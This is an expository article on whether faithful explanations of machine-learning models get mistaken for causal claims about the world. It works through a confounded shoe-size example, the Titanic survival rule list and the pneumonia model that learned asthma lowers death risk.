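# Whether faithful explanations of a model can be mistaken for causal explanations of the world

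## What an explanation of a model says and what it leaves open

An explanation of a machine-learning model describes how the model arrives at its predictions. Demand for such explanations grew in the 2010s, as banks, hospitals and courts began using models that nobody could understand by reading them. Explainable AI became a formal research field with a 2016 programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). The explanations that reach the public are often short sentences containing the word "because", such as "the bank refused the loan because the applicant's income was too low".

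Even if such a sentence is entirely accurate about the model, a reader may take it as a claim about what would happen to people if their circumstances changed, and that claim may be wrong. Experiments can test whether readers make this inference. How sound it is depends on how models learn.

### How a model learns to predict

A supervised model learns from past cases, each of which pairs features X (such as a borrower's age, income and number of open loans) with a known outcome Y (whether the borrower repaid). Training searches a family of functions f for one whose predictions Ŷ = f(X) are close to the recorded outcomes, as measured by a loss function such as the squared difference between Y and Ŷ.

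*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) notes that the best possible predictor under squared loss is E[Y | X], the average outcome among cases that share the features X. So a learner with unlimited data that made no mistakes would learn how X and Y are associated in the data. E[Y | X] need not equal the average outcome after somebody changes X.

Training keeps any association stable enough to lower the error, whatever its cause. A disease produces its symptoms, so a symptom predicts the disease, and a model can use the symptom as readily as it uses a real cause of the disease. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, wrote that the associations such models learn "are not guaranteed to reflect causal relationships", but noted that researchers often use the models in the hope of learning about the natural world.

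A frequent source of trouble is a confounder, a common cause of the feature and the outcome. Primary-school children with larger shoes read better because older children have bigger feet and have had more years of lessons. In an invented example, half the children are six and half are ten, and 10% of the six-year-olds and 90% of the ten-year-olds wear large shoes. Regardless of shoe size, 20% of the six-year-olds and 90% of the ten-year-olds read fluently. As a result, 83% of the children in large shoes read fluently, compared with 27% of those in small shoes.

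A model with shoe size as its only input would learn this gap and classify 78% of the children correctly. It would be perfectly accurate to explain that the model predicted "fluent" because a child's shoes were large, but giving children larger shoes would not teach them to read.

If the model also had the child's age as an input, shoe size would add nothing and a well-trained model could ignore it. How a model uses a feature depends on which other features it has. In Lipton's example, a model might associate flu vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether its inputs include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

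### Faithful explanations

A faithful explanation correctly describes how the model got from its inputs to its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argued that most methods probably cannot be perfectly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is in a given use. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this definition of faithfulness, but it describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem because different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

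Faithfulness concerns only the model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning not to confuse it with giving the true grounds for an answer. A sound argument for the right answer is an unfaithful explanation if the model reached that answer some other way. If a model uses shoe size to predict reading ability, a faithful explanation of it will contain a poor argument about reading.

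Some models serve as their own explanation because people can read them directly. A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. A well-known one predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. An additive model computes a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up. Linear regression is the simplest case. But Lipton points out that a long enough rule list, or a linear model with enough features, can be harder to understand than a small neural network.

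For models that nobody can read, researchers compute an explanation afterwards. Three methods come up throughout the debate:

- Shapley attribution, which many people use through the software package SHAP, divides a prediction among the features as credits that add up to its difference from the average prediction.
- Partial dependence is the average prediction when one feature takes a given value for everyone and the other features keep their observed values.
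- A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs, usually as small as possible, that would have led the model to a different prediction.

### Three readings of one sentence

The standard example of a counterfactual explanation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. It begins "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000", and goes on to tell the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. Add the assumption that the bank's model predicts repayment, and that the bank lends when the predicted chance is high enough. The word "because" can then carry any of these claims:

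- A claim about the model. Enter £45,000 in the income field, leave every other field alone, and the prediction rises past the bank's threshold. In symbols, f(x) changes when the income entry in x changes.
- A claim of association. Past borrowers who earned £45,000 repaid more often than those who earned £30,000. The relevant quantity is P(Y | X = x), the probability of the outcome among cases where the feature has the value x.
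- A causal claim about the world. If people's incomes actually rose from £30,000 to £45,000, more of them would repay. The relevant quantity here is P(Y | do(X = x)).

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Anyone with access to the model can check the claim about the model in seconds by running it twice. Checking the association requires a set of loan records. Checking the causal claim requires an experiment, or records combined with assumptions about what causes what.

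In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(X = x) means that someone sets X to the value x from outside, overriding whatever would otherwise have determined it. P(Y | X = x) describes Y among the observed cases that already have the value x. It can differ from P(Y | do(X = x)) because those cases usually differ from the rest in other ways too.

The children's shoes show the difference in arithmetic. Write z for age, and assume that age is the only confounder. Then:

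P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(Y | x, z) · P(z | x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | x, z) · P(z)

Both lines average the reading rate over the two ages, but with different weights. Among children observed in large shoes, 90% are ten years old, so the first line gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. If a school puts every child in large shoes, half the children are still ten, so the second line gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Putting every child in small shoes also gives 0.55, so shoe size has no effect on reading. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) describes the general pattern, in which intervening on one feature makes it independent of the others but leaves the relationships among the others unchanged.

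The answer is probably less stark for loans, because more money presumably does make repayment easier. But if a steady job both raises people's income and helps them keep up repayments in bad months, the difference in repayment between people earning £30,000 and £45,000 overstates what a pay rise alone would do. The model's explanation is not enough to determine by how much.

Raskutti and colleagues define irrelevance for each reading. A feature is irrelevant to the function if changing it never changes f. It is statistically irrelevant if Y is independent of it, and they distinguish independence overall from independence given the other features. It is causally irrelevant if intervening to set its value never changes the distribution of Y. In the shoe model, shoe size is relevant to the function and statistically relevant but causally irrelevant, and this result does not come from a modelling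 error.

### Why "because" is the right word

Causal language is appropriate in explanations of models because inputs cause outputs inside the computation. Janzing and colleagues separate a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm, and treat only the entered values as causes of the output. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's income, the prediction changes but the applicant's actual income does not. The analyst can also set each input at will, so confounding doesn't prevent them from finding out what the model responds to.

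Janzing and colleagues show that an explanation can go wrong when it neglects the difference between observing an input's value and setting it, even for someone who cares only about the model. In their example, two yes-or-no inputs always agree in the data, and the model uses the first and ignores the second. One way of computing Shapley values looks up the cases in which the second input has its observed value. Since the first input always matches it, the ignored input gets a credit of plus or minus a quarter. If the analyst instead sets the second input and lets the first vary as it usually does, the ignored input correctly gets zero.

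Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who considers a person trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The belief would have been different if the person had been born under a different star sign, so the sign does explain the belief. But this explanation is only about the believer and gives us no information about Capricorns. Wachter and colleagues built counterfactual explanations on this kind of dependence, and they state that the method does not rely on knowing the causal structure of the world.

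Readers risk mistaking a statement about the model for one about the world. Dassen, in *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, expects that inexperienced users of partial dependence plots may be tempted to apply an insight about the model to the real world. Afroogh and colleagues partly blame terms such as "reasons" and "decision factors", and insist that "by default, XAI explains the model, not the world". Others have tried to make the distinction explicit. Zhao (2024), in a webinar, treated "explaining a machine" and "explaining the real world" as two problems with separate notation. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, suggest labelling explanations as M-type (model) or W-type (world).

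The word "counterfactual" adds to the confusion because two fields use it differently, as *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) describes. A researcher in causal inference specifies a change, such as a patient taking a drug, and estimates the real outcome that would follow. Someone computing a counterfactual explanation specifies a prediction, such as the model's approval, and searches for inputs that would produce it. This search draws on correlations in the training data.

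Loans complicate any clean division between model and world, because the bank's model is the mechanism by which the bank decides, and so is itself part of the world. Tull and colleagues accept this. A correct claim about the model is therefore also a correct claim about how the bank decides on a given set of entries. It is not a claim about who would default, and it does not guarantee that a real pay rise would have the predicted effect on the decision, because a new job may also change other entries on the form.

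### A different failure from unfaithfulness

Critics of explainable AI are often concerned with a different problem, that many explanations misdescribe the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists unfaithfulness, meaning inconsistency with the model and its data, among the main faults of explanations in use. Afroogh and colleagues mention an explanation which suggested that a criminal-justice model depended on race, when it more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data. Jacovi and Goldberg think a judge who trusts a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending may be in the worst position.

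A better explanation method would fix that problem, but it wouldn't stop people from misreading the explanation as causal. Suppose the judge receives a completely faithful explanation that the model predicts reoffending because the defendant is unemployed. The judge concludes that ordering the defendant to find work would lower the risk. That may be true, but unemployment might instead predict reoffending because, say, addiction contributes to both, and the explanation would be the same in either case.

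Even when a model predicts accurately, an explanation of its predictions doesn't establish what causes the outcome. Tull and colleagues imagine a model that gives a person a 15% chance of a stroke within five years, and they stipulate that this is the true probability for someone with that person's features. An explanation method then assigns importance scores to age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index. They call it foolish to use those scores to decide how to prevent a stroke. Changing one feature in real life may change the others, the link between a feature and stroke may be spurious, and the model wasn't trained to determine how to prevent strokes.

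## The Titanic rule list and the warnings of 2016 and 2017

The three readings of "because" are easy to try out on the Titanic rule list, since the whole model fits in four lines and the records behind it are public. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, used it as the opening example for a method of learning rule lists from data. They mainly wanted to give doctors a stroke-risk score that was as easy to read as the existing one and more accurate.

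### Four rules and a "because"

The method first collects every condition, such as "male and adult", that applies to enough people. It then searches through possible lists by moving, adding or removing one condition at a time, favouring short lists that fit the outcomes. Each rule's probability is the share of survivors among the people it applies to, leaving out anyone covered by an earlier rule. The method adds one imaginary survivor and one imaginary death to each count so that small groups don't produce extreme figures.

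| Rule | Published survival probability (95% credible interval) | Survivors in the public table |
|---|---|---|
| If male and adult | 21% (19–23%) | 338 of 1,667 (20.3%) |
| Else if third class | 44% (38–51%) | 103 of 244 (42.2%) |
| Else if first class | 96% (92–99%) | 146 of 150 (97.3%) |
| Else | 88% (82–94%) | 124 of 140 (88.6%) |

The last column applies the same rules to the table of 2,201 passengers and crew that Letham and colleagues used, which comes with the statistics software R. According to the R Documentation page *Survival of passengers on the Titanic*, the British Board of Trade collected the figures when it investigated the sinking, and primary sources disagree on the exact numbers. The published probabilities differ from those in the full table by up to two percentage points, perhaps because Letham and colleagues fitted the list to only part of it.

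The order of the rules matters. The first rule already covers the men, so the 44% applies only to the women and children of third class. The survival rate for third class as a whole was 25%.

To show how the list explains a prediction, Letham and colleagues give the example of a passenger whose predicted chance of survival is below one half "because he or she was in the 3rd class". The "because" could give the reason for the prediction or the reason for the death. The preceding sentence favours the first reading, since it describes the list as providing an explanation for each prediction. But they don't clarify the "because" any further, and they never warn that a feature in a rule may not cause the outcome, either for the Titanic or for strokes. They recommend interpretable models for being "both concise and convincing".

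The paper is about prediction, and the sentence is correct as a statement about a prediction, so it would be unfair to call it an error.

The missing caveat matters more for the stroke list, which Letham and colleagues learned from the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat. Its first rule assigns a 59% risk of stroke within a year to patients over 60 with hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body. They explain that hemiplegia often results from an earlier severe stroke, so it is a very good predictor. But the rule gives no reason to think that treating the paralysis would prevent the next stroke.

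### The three readings on the public table

Dawson (1995), in *The "Unusual Episode" Data Revisited*, compiled the R table from the Board of Trade's report for statistics classes. The counts below come from the accompanying data file, *Population at Risk and Death Rates for an Unusual Episode*.

| Survivors | First class | Second class | Third class | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 57 of 175 (32.6%) | 14 of 168 (8.3%) | 75 of 462 (16.2%) | 192 of 862 (22.3%) |
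| Women | 140 of 144 (97.2%) | 80 of 93 (86.0%) | 76 of 165 (46.1%) | 20 of 23 (87.0%) |
| Boys | 5 of 5 | 11 of 11 | 13 of 48 (27.1%) | – |
| Girls | 1 of 1 | 13 of 13 | 14 of 31 (45.2%) | – |
| All | 203 of 325 (62.5%) | 118 of 285 (41.4%) | 178 of 706 (25.2%) | 212 of 885 (24.0%) |

The model gives a woman in third class a 44% probability of survival, and changing her class to first raises it to 96%. This is a true claim about the model. It is also true that class was associated with survival, since 97% of first-class women survived and only 46% of those in third class did. Neither fact settles the causal question of whether a first-class ticket would have saved some of the women who died.

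The list's first rule applies to a man in third class, so a faithful explanation of his prediction is that he was an adult male. Changing his class would not change the prediction, because the list gives every man a 21% chance of survival. Yet men in first class survived twice as often as men in third class, and men in second class survived half as often as men in third. A reader who took the list as an explanation of who survived might conclude that class made no difference to men, who were three quarters of the people on board. Someone can therefore misread a faithful explanation by treating a feature's absence as evidence that it had no effect, as well as by treating its presence as evidence that it did.

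The reason given for a prediction also depends on which list the method happens to return. Letham and colleagues describe theirs as "possibly one of many such lists", and they note that most problems allow a large number of about equally good models, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. It is easy to write another list for the same table:

- If third class, 25% survive.
- Else if male and adult, 22% survive.
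- Else, 93% survive.

If each list predicts survival whenever its probability is above one half, the two lists make the same prediction for all 2,201 people. Both predict death for every man and for everyone in third class, and survival for the remaining 290. Both are right about 1,740 people, or 79%. But the explanation for a third-class man's predicted death is his class under the new list and his being an adult male under the published one. Both explanations are faithful. The sinking happened only once, so they can't differ because of what killed him.

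The published list estimates the probabilities better than the other list does. Letham and colleagues think the variety could be helpful because it gives the user a choice of models. They also found that the stroke lists they learned from different portions of the data overlapped a good deal. This suggests that the method is stable, but a stable association can still come from a confounder.

### From 37 points to 31

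The table allows a partial test of the causal reading. The plain difference in survival between first and third class is

203/325 − 178/706 = 62.5% − 25.2% = 37.2 percentage points (before rounding).

Some of this difference arises because women and children, whom the crew gave priority for the lifeboats, made up 46% of first class and 35% of third class. Standardising removes this part of the difference by calculating how many people would have survived if both classes had carried the same mix of men, women, boys and girls, and each group had kept its actual survival rate in that class.

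A natural choice for the common mix is all 1,031 people in the two classes. The first row of the table below, for example, multiplies 637 men by 57/175 and, separately, by 75/462.

| Group | People in both classes | Survivors at first-class rates | Survivors at third-class rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 637 | 207.48 | 103.41 |
| Women | 309 | 300.42 | 142.33 |
| Boys | 53 | 53.00 | 14.35 |
| Girls | 32 | 32.00 | 14.45 |
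| Total | 1,031 | 592.90 | 274.54 |

Dividing the totals by 1,031 gives 57.5% and 26.6%, a difference of 30.9 points. About six of the original 37 points therefore reflect who travelled in each class. The gap changes little with the choice of mix. It is 30.0 points with third class's mix and 32.8 with first class's.

The children are the weakest part of the calculation. One girl in first class represents all 32 girls, and five boys represent 53. Dawson later added a note that more detailed passenger records show one child in first class died, contrary to the official figures. Without the children, the gap is 27.7 points.

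If sex and age were the only confounders, the 31 points would estimate the effect of class, by the same averaging that removed the effect of shoe size on reading. But there were probably others, because class was also related to wealth, nationality, language and the reason for travelling, none of which the table records.

Frey, Savage and Torgler (2009), in *Surviving the Titanic Disaster*, had richer records on 2,207 people. Their regression for passengers controlled for sex, age group, nationality and whether a person travelled alone, and still found that first-class passengers' chance of survival was about 41 percentage points higher than that of third-class passengers. That figure is not directly comparable with the 31, because it comes from a fitted curve and varies with the kind of passenger it is calculated for. But it suggests that nationality alone doesn't explain the gap.

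Frey and colleagues call the disaster a quasi-natural experiment because the shock came from outside and struck everyone on board. This helps with some questions about how people behave in an emergency. But passengers had sorted themselves into classes long before the collision, mostly by what they could pay, so a comparison between classes can still be confounded.

The causal claim also leaves unclear how many passengers are imagined to change class. Hall (1986), in *Social Class and Survival on the S.S. Titanic*, reports that the lifeboats had 1,178 places, about half the number of people on board, although some boats left partly empty. Moving one emigrant into first class might have saved that person, but moving hundreds might have changed who else got a seat. The standardised difference does not account for this possibility.

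Methods designed to find causes also need assumptions. *Discovering Reliable Causal Rules* (2020) searched Titanic data for the conditions with the largest effect on survival and found that they were being female and in first or second class, with an estimated effect of 58 points. The researchers acknowledged that they did not know the complete causal graph, meaning the full set of causal links among the variables. They dropped the fare because they argued that it determines the class. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) instead produced a graph in which third class lowers survival through a low fare. The two papers therefore disagree about whether fare determines class or class determines fare.

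### Why third-class passengers died

In *The "Unusual Episode" and a Second Statistics Course*, Simonoff (1997) gave students the survival table and a series of regression models fitted to it, with every clue to the event removed, and asked them what had happened. Of the 30 who handed in a guess, only three identified the sinking. Eleven guessed a disease, six a military engagement and four gunshots. This unplanned result shows how little the students could infer about the mechanism from an accurate description of how survival varied with status, sex and age, since that description was compatible with causes as different as an epidemic and a war.

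Historians have had to use other evidence, such as deck plans and testimony, and they disagree about part of the answer. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry of 1912 denied that the crew had treated third-class passengers unfairly. Its *Account of the Saving and Rescue of those who Survived* attributed their deaths to their greater reluctance to leave the ship, their unwillingness to part with their baggage, and the difficulty of bringing them up from quarters at the far ends of the ship.

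Hall considers the investigation superficial. No third-class passenger gave evidence to it, and Hall cites two later writers on cases in which the crew kept third-class passengers off the first-class deck. The boats hung in the first- and second-class areas, and third-class passengers had to reach them through a maze of ladders and passageways. One of the ship's officers said that he had needed two weeks to find his way around with confidence. Hall also names a policy of looking after first- and second-class passengers first, while those in third class had to fend for themselves. (Hall writes that the inquiry rejected the ship's layout as an explanation, although the passage of its report on third class does list the distant quarters among the causes.)

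Hall tested one rival explanation, the inquiry's suggestion that many emigrants died because they did not understand instructions in English. Among third-class men, 60 of 300 non-British emigrants survived (20%), compared with 17 of 131 British ones (13%). Among women and children, the rates were almost equal, at 41% and 42%. Hall found no statistically reliable difference between the groups, which counts against language as a major cause.

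Later writers largely agree that third-class passengers had trouble reaching the boats, but dispute whether anyone intended it. David Gleicher's 2006 book *The Rescue of the Third Class on the Titanic* explains in its *Introduction* that the ship's rules normally kept third-class passengers off the boat deck. Its chapter *Except the Rules* treats as indisputable that few of them reached the boats, and examines how far the authorities were responsible. The historian Butler, quoted in Encyclopedia Titanica's *John Edward Hart Dubious Hero*, thinks the crew had no policy of discrimination and overlooked third class. Frey and colleagues wanted to test the effect of distance from the boats, but they had cabin locations for only 325 people. Of these, 64% had survived, twice the rate for everyone on board, so the sample was badly skewed.

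The causal claim depends on which of these explanations is right. If people died because their cabins were far from the boats or because stewards attended to other passengers first, a first-class ticket would have helped the same person survive. If they died because emigrants would not abandon all they owned, a better cabin would have helped less, since they would still have had their baggage. The survival rates and the rule list would be the same in both cases.

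Travelling in third class probably did lower a person's chance of survival. Even the 1912 inquiry, which was keen to deny unfair treatment, accepted that the location of the third-class quarters played a part. But the evidence comes from what people know about the ship and the evacuation. Someone with only the rule list could not have told this case apart from that of the children's shoes.

### What Lipton and Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote

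Within two years of the rule list's publication, two widely read papers on interpretability raised the question of causality in general terms. Lipton's 2016 paper lists causality as one of several things people hope to get from an interpretable model. Lipton gives two examples of associations that a simple regression might reveal, one between thalidomide and birth defects and the other between smoking and lung cancer. Both turned out to be causal, which shows why the hope is reasonable, but Lipton immediately adds that an unobserved confounder could always explain such an association.

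Lipton proposes using the interpretation as a source of hypotheses that scientists could then test by experiment. On this view, a reader of the Titanic list may reasonably wonder whether class affected survival, but would be wrong to conclude that it did without further evidence. Lipton also mentions methods for inferring causes without experiments, and notes that they tend to rely on strong assumptions. For a shipwreck in 1912, researchers have only such methods and historical evidence.

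Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, list causality with fairness, privacy, reliability and other properties that people may want a system to have. They define causality to mean that when an input is altered, the change in output that the model predicts "will occur in the real system". By this definition, causality is a standard that a model can meet or fail.

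Changing a woman's class from third to first raises her predicted chance of survival by 52 percentage points, so the rule list meets the definition only if actually moving her to first class would have raised her chance by that much. For a man the predicted change is zero, so to meet the definition, class must also have made no difference to men's survival, which is hard to believe given the historical evidence.

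Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations can help people judge whether a system has the properties they want. They write that one can give a feasible explanation that "fails to correspond to a causal structure, exposing a potential ...". For instance, a doctor who sees hemiplegia at the top of the stroke list knows that it results from earlier strokes and will not mistake it for a target for prevention.

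Lipton's scientist does not yet know the causal structure and uses the model to get ideas about it, whereas the reader in Doshi-Velez and Kim's example must already know enough about that structure to notice that the explanation conflicts with it. The second use gives little protection to a reader without that knowledge, such as one of Simonoff's students, who might take the explanation itself as the missing information.

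Neither paper measured what readers conclude. Lipton does not count how many researchers draw conclusions about the world from their models, or how many of them are mistaken. The two papers are good evidence that specialists had identified the problem by 2016 and 2017, but they provide no evidence of how common the mistake is.

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose experiments with human subjects, and one of them comes close to addressing the question. The experimenter shows people an input, a prediction and an explanation, and asks what would have to change for the model to give a different prediction. Because this tests the claim about the model, a participant could correctly answer that the woman's entry should change from third class to first while holding any belief about why she drowned.

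Lipton describes a real pneumonia model, built by Caruana and colleagues, that assigned a lower risk of death to patients with asthma. This learned association could have harmed people if a hospital had acted on it. Lipton discusses it as a problem of transferability, meaning whether a model still works when its use changes the conditions it was trained under.

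## The pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers risk

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe the history of the pneumonia model that Lipton mentions. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Researchers hoped this would let doctors admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is much cheaper and, for people who are only mildly ill, also safer.

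One of the methods was a rule learner, a program that searches patient records for if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example of a rule that predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and their blood oxygen is above a certain level. According to Caruana and colleagues, the program also produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than patients in general.

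The rule that asthma lowers risk was true of the records, though doctors expected the opposite. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana and colleagues add that asthmatics are at much higher risk if they are not hospitalized.

The most accurate models in the project were neural nets, which nobody could interpret. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the nets had too. They knew several ways to fix that fault, but they worried about others they couldn't see, such as a net learning that pregnancy lowers risk because pregnant women also get aggressive treatment. So they chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

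### What the project's own papers record

Caruana took part in the project, so the 2015 account is first-hand, but it appeared about twenty years after the work. It cites three of the project's papers, and none mentions the asthma rule or a decision not to use neural nets on patients.

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) listed asthma among the inputs and described sets of 90 to 427 rules, but did not report a rule about asthma. They wrote that neural nets have the weakness of being difficult for people to inspect or add medical expertise to, which fits the later account. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) studied a second group of 2,287 patients. Their final 35 rules did not use asthma. They estimated how much money a neural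 net could save and did not warn against neural nets.

Members of the project also published other work, such as *The use of physician domain knowledge to improve the learning of rule-based models* (Ambrosino and Buchanan, 1999), so the omission from three papers is only weak evidence against the story.

The team probably gave up less accuracy than the story suggests. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the neural nets had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the bad outcome above a random patient who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The 2005 paper by Cooper and colleagues has the same two figures, but the rule learner scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the best net. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 with fewer training cases, so its 0.774 may have come from an unlucky choice of variables.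 In the 1997 comparison, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

The explanation for the pattern is less well established than the pattern itself. None of these papers compares how hospitals treated asthmatics and other patients, and the 46 features in the main dataset do not include intensive care. In a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana gave a second reason, that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. A third possible reason is that doctors admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia whom they would have sent home if they had not had asthma. Because the main dataset contains only people in hospital, the asthmatics in it would then have been less ill to begin with.

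Sending the asthmatics home would kill some of them if intensive care was what saved them, but it might do much less harm if they were less ill from the start. The model would learn the same rule in either case, just as it would under the competing explanations of why third-class passengers drowned. People who worked with the doctors credited intensive care, which is plausible, but they didn't publish a measurement of its effect.

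### An additive model of the same patients

Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger of the project's datasets with a newer kind of model. It covers 14,199 adults whom 78 American hospitals treated for pneumonia in 1987 and 1988, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. The model is a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and can take any shape that fits the data. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features and can be viewed as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

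The training program first fit the best model it could with single features, using many small decision trees. It then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how well they accounted for the remaining errors, and kept ten. The resulting model has 56 terms and, like the Titanic rule list, is its own explanation.

The left-hand side of the formula is the log odds of death, and each graph shows how much one feature adds to it. The program shifts every graph so that its average over the training patients is zero. With a baseline risk of 10%, the log odds start at −2.2. The age graph is at about −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 for patients aged 86. If no other feature contributes anything, the younger patient has a predicted risk of 7.8% and the older one 13.6%. Adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, whatever the starting odds.

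The model's AUC on 4,352 patients held back from training was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which people cannot read. The differences are small, but Caruana and colleagues got a readable model without giving up accuracy.

The later model learned the asthma pattern again. Its graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the team in the 1990s had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. They say they would remove or edit both graphs if further investigation confirms this.

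Another graph concerns blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Most patients have a value of zero, which means nobody measured it or it was assumed to be normal. The model gives these patients a lower risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy, so a hospital could not save lives by cancelling it.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, so the problem was not specific to machine learning. McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues (2017) argue more generally in *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine?* that concerns about machine learning in medical decisions may be appropriate but are not specific to it.

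### Why the graphs invite a causal reading

Caruana and colleagues recognised this risk, writing that because their models are intelligible, it is "tempting to interpret them causally". They say that the models accurately explain their own predictions but are still based on correlation, and that adding or removing features and retraining the model would change some of the graphs for the other features. The effect of asthma on a patient's lungs does not depend on which features a hospital records, so a graph that depends on them can't simply show that effect.

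One of the model's 46 features counts how many of ten diseases a patient has, and a table in Cooper and colleagues' 1997 paper lists asthma as one of the ten. The asthma graph in effect compares patients who match on every other feature, including this count, so it compares an asthmatic with someone who has a different disease instead, such as cancer or heart failure. If asthma is less deadly than most of the other diseases, the graph could show a lower risk for asthmatics even if doctors gave them no special treatment.

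This would not explain the rule from the 1990s, which compared asthmatics with patients in general. But it means that a reader who looks only at the asthma graph can misjudge even the model. Adding asthma to the record of somebody with no other disease also raises the disease count from zero to one, and the graph for the count shows a higher risk at one than at zero.

Keeping the features fixed doesn't settle the graphs completely either. Take any function h of age, add it to the age graph and subtract it from the heat map for age and cancer:

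f(age) + f(age, cancer) = [f(age) + h(age)] + [f(age, cancer) − h(age)]

Every patient gets the same prediction as before, but the age graph now has a different shape. Caruana pointed out in the 2017 talk that this is possible. The training program puts as much of the risk as it can into the single-feature graphs. That convention is sensible, but it still partly determines how much of the risk appears in the age graph.

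The wording of the 2015 paper doesn't help readers distinguish claims about the model from claims about the world. Caruana and colleagues write that terms with scores above zero "increase risk" and terms below zero "decrease risk", and that being young "significantly reduces" the risk of dying. In context this refers to the predicted risk, but the same verbs could describe a drug that saves lives. They also write that models trained on these records "incorrectly learn that asthma lowers risk". The claim that asthma lowers risk was correct as a statement of association and wrong only as a causal claim or a guide to treatment.

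Caruana and colleagues are more explicit about their second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted probability of 93%, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, several of them for chemotherapy. Someone who interpreted these contributions as causal might stop the drugs. Caruana and colleagues instead infer that the patient's cancer may not be responding to treatment. They state that "the model is not causal" and leave it to human experts to work out the causes.

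### Who would notice

The team caught the asthma rule because they could read it and already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, which is the kind of check Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped for.

Suppose instead that an asthmatic patient with a bad cough sees the graph and concludes that asthma offers some protection against pneumonia, so there is no hurry to see a doctor. The graph is completely faithful to the model, but nothing in it would reveal the patient's mistake.

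Experts have a milder version of the same problem, because they are most likely to question a pattern that contradicts their beliefs. The graph for cancer shows a higher risk, as doctors would expect. If doctors treated pneumonia less aggressively in patients already dying of cancer, those decisions would account for part of the increase, but few readers would think to ask whether this had happened. The team in the 1990s even missed the patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain, which are about as surprising as the one for asthma.

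The case shows that a faithful explanation can be dangerously wrong if someone reads it causally, but not how often people make that mistake. Nobody made it here, because the people who read the rule rejected it. The main danger to patients also didn't depend on anyone reading an explanation. A hospital that followed the neural net's predictions could have sent asthmatics home without anybody knowing that asthma played a role.

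### Editing the asthma graph

Caruana and colleagues propose that an expert either delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Deleting it treats asthma as making no difference, which is probably still too optimistic for a patient who might go home. To redraw it, the expert has to choose how much asthma adds to the score. If the other features leave a patient at 10% risk, adding 0.5 for asthma gives a risk of 15%, and adding 1 gives 23%.

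Nobody can use these records to estimate the risk of death for an asthmatic patient treated at home, which is the relevant quantity, because every patient in the dataset was in hospital. More records of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the risk for patients treated in hospital. Caruana gives a similar example in an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal. If a hospital gives aspirin every day to every patient with a certain heart condition, no model can learn from the hospital's records what would happen without the aspirin.

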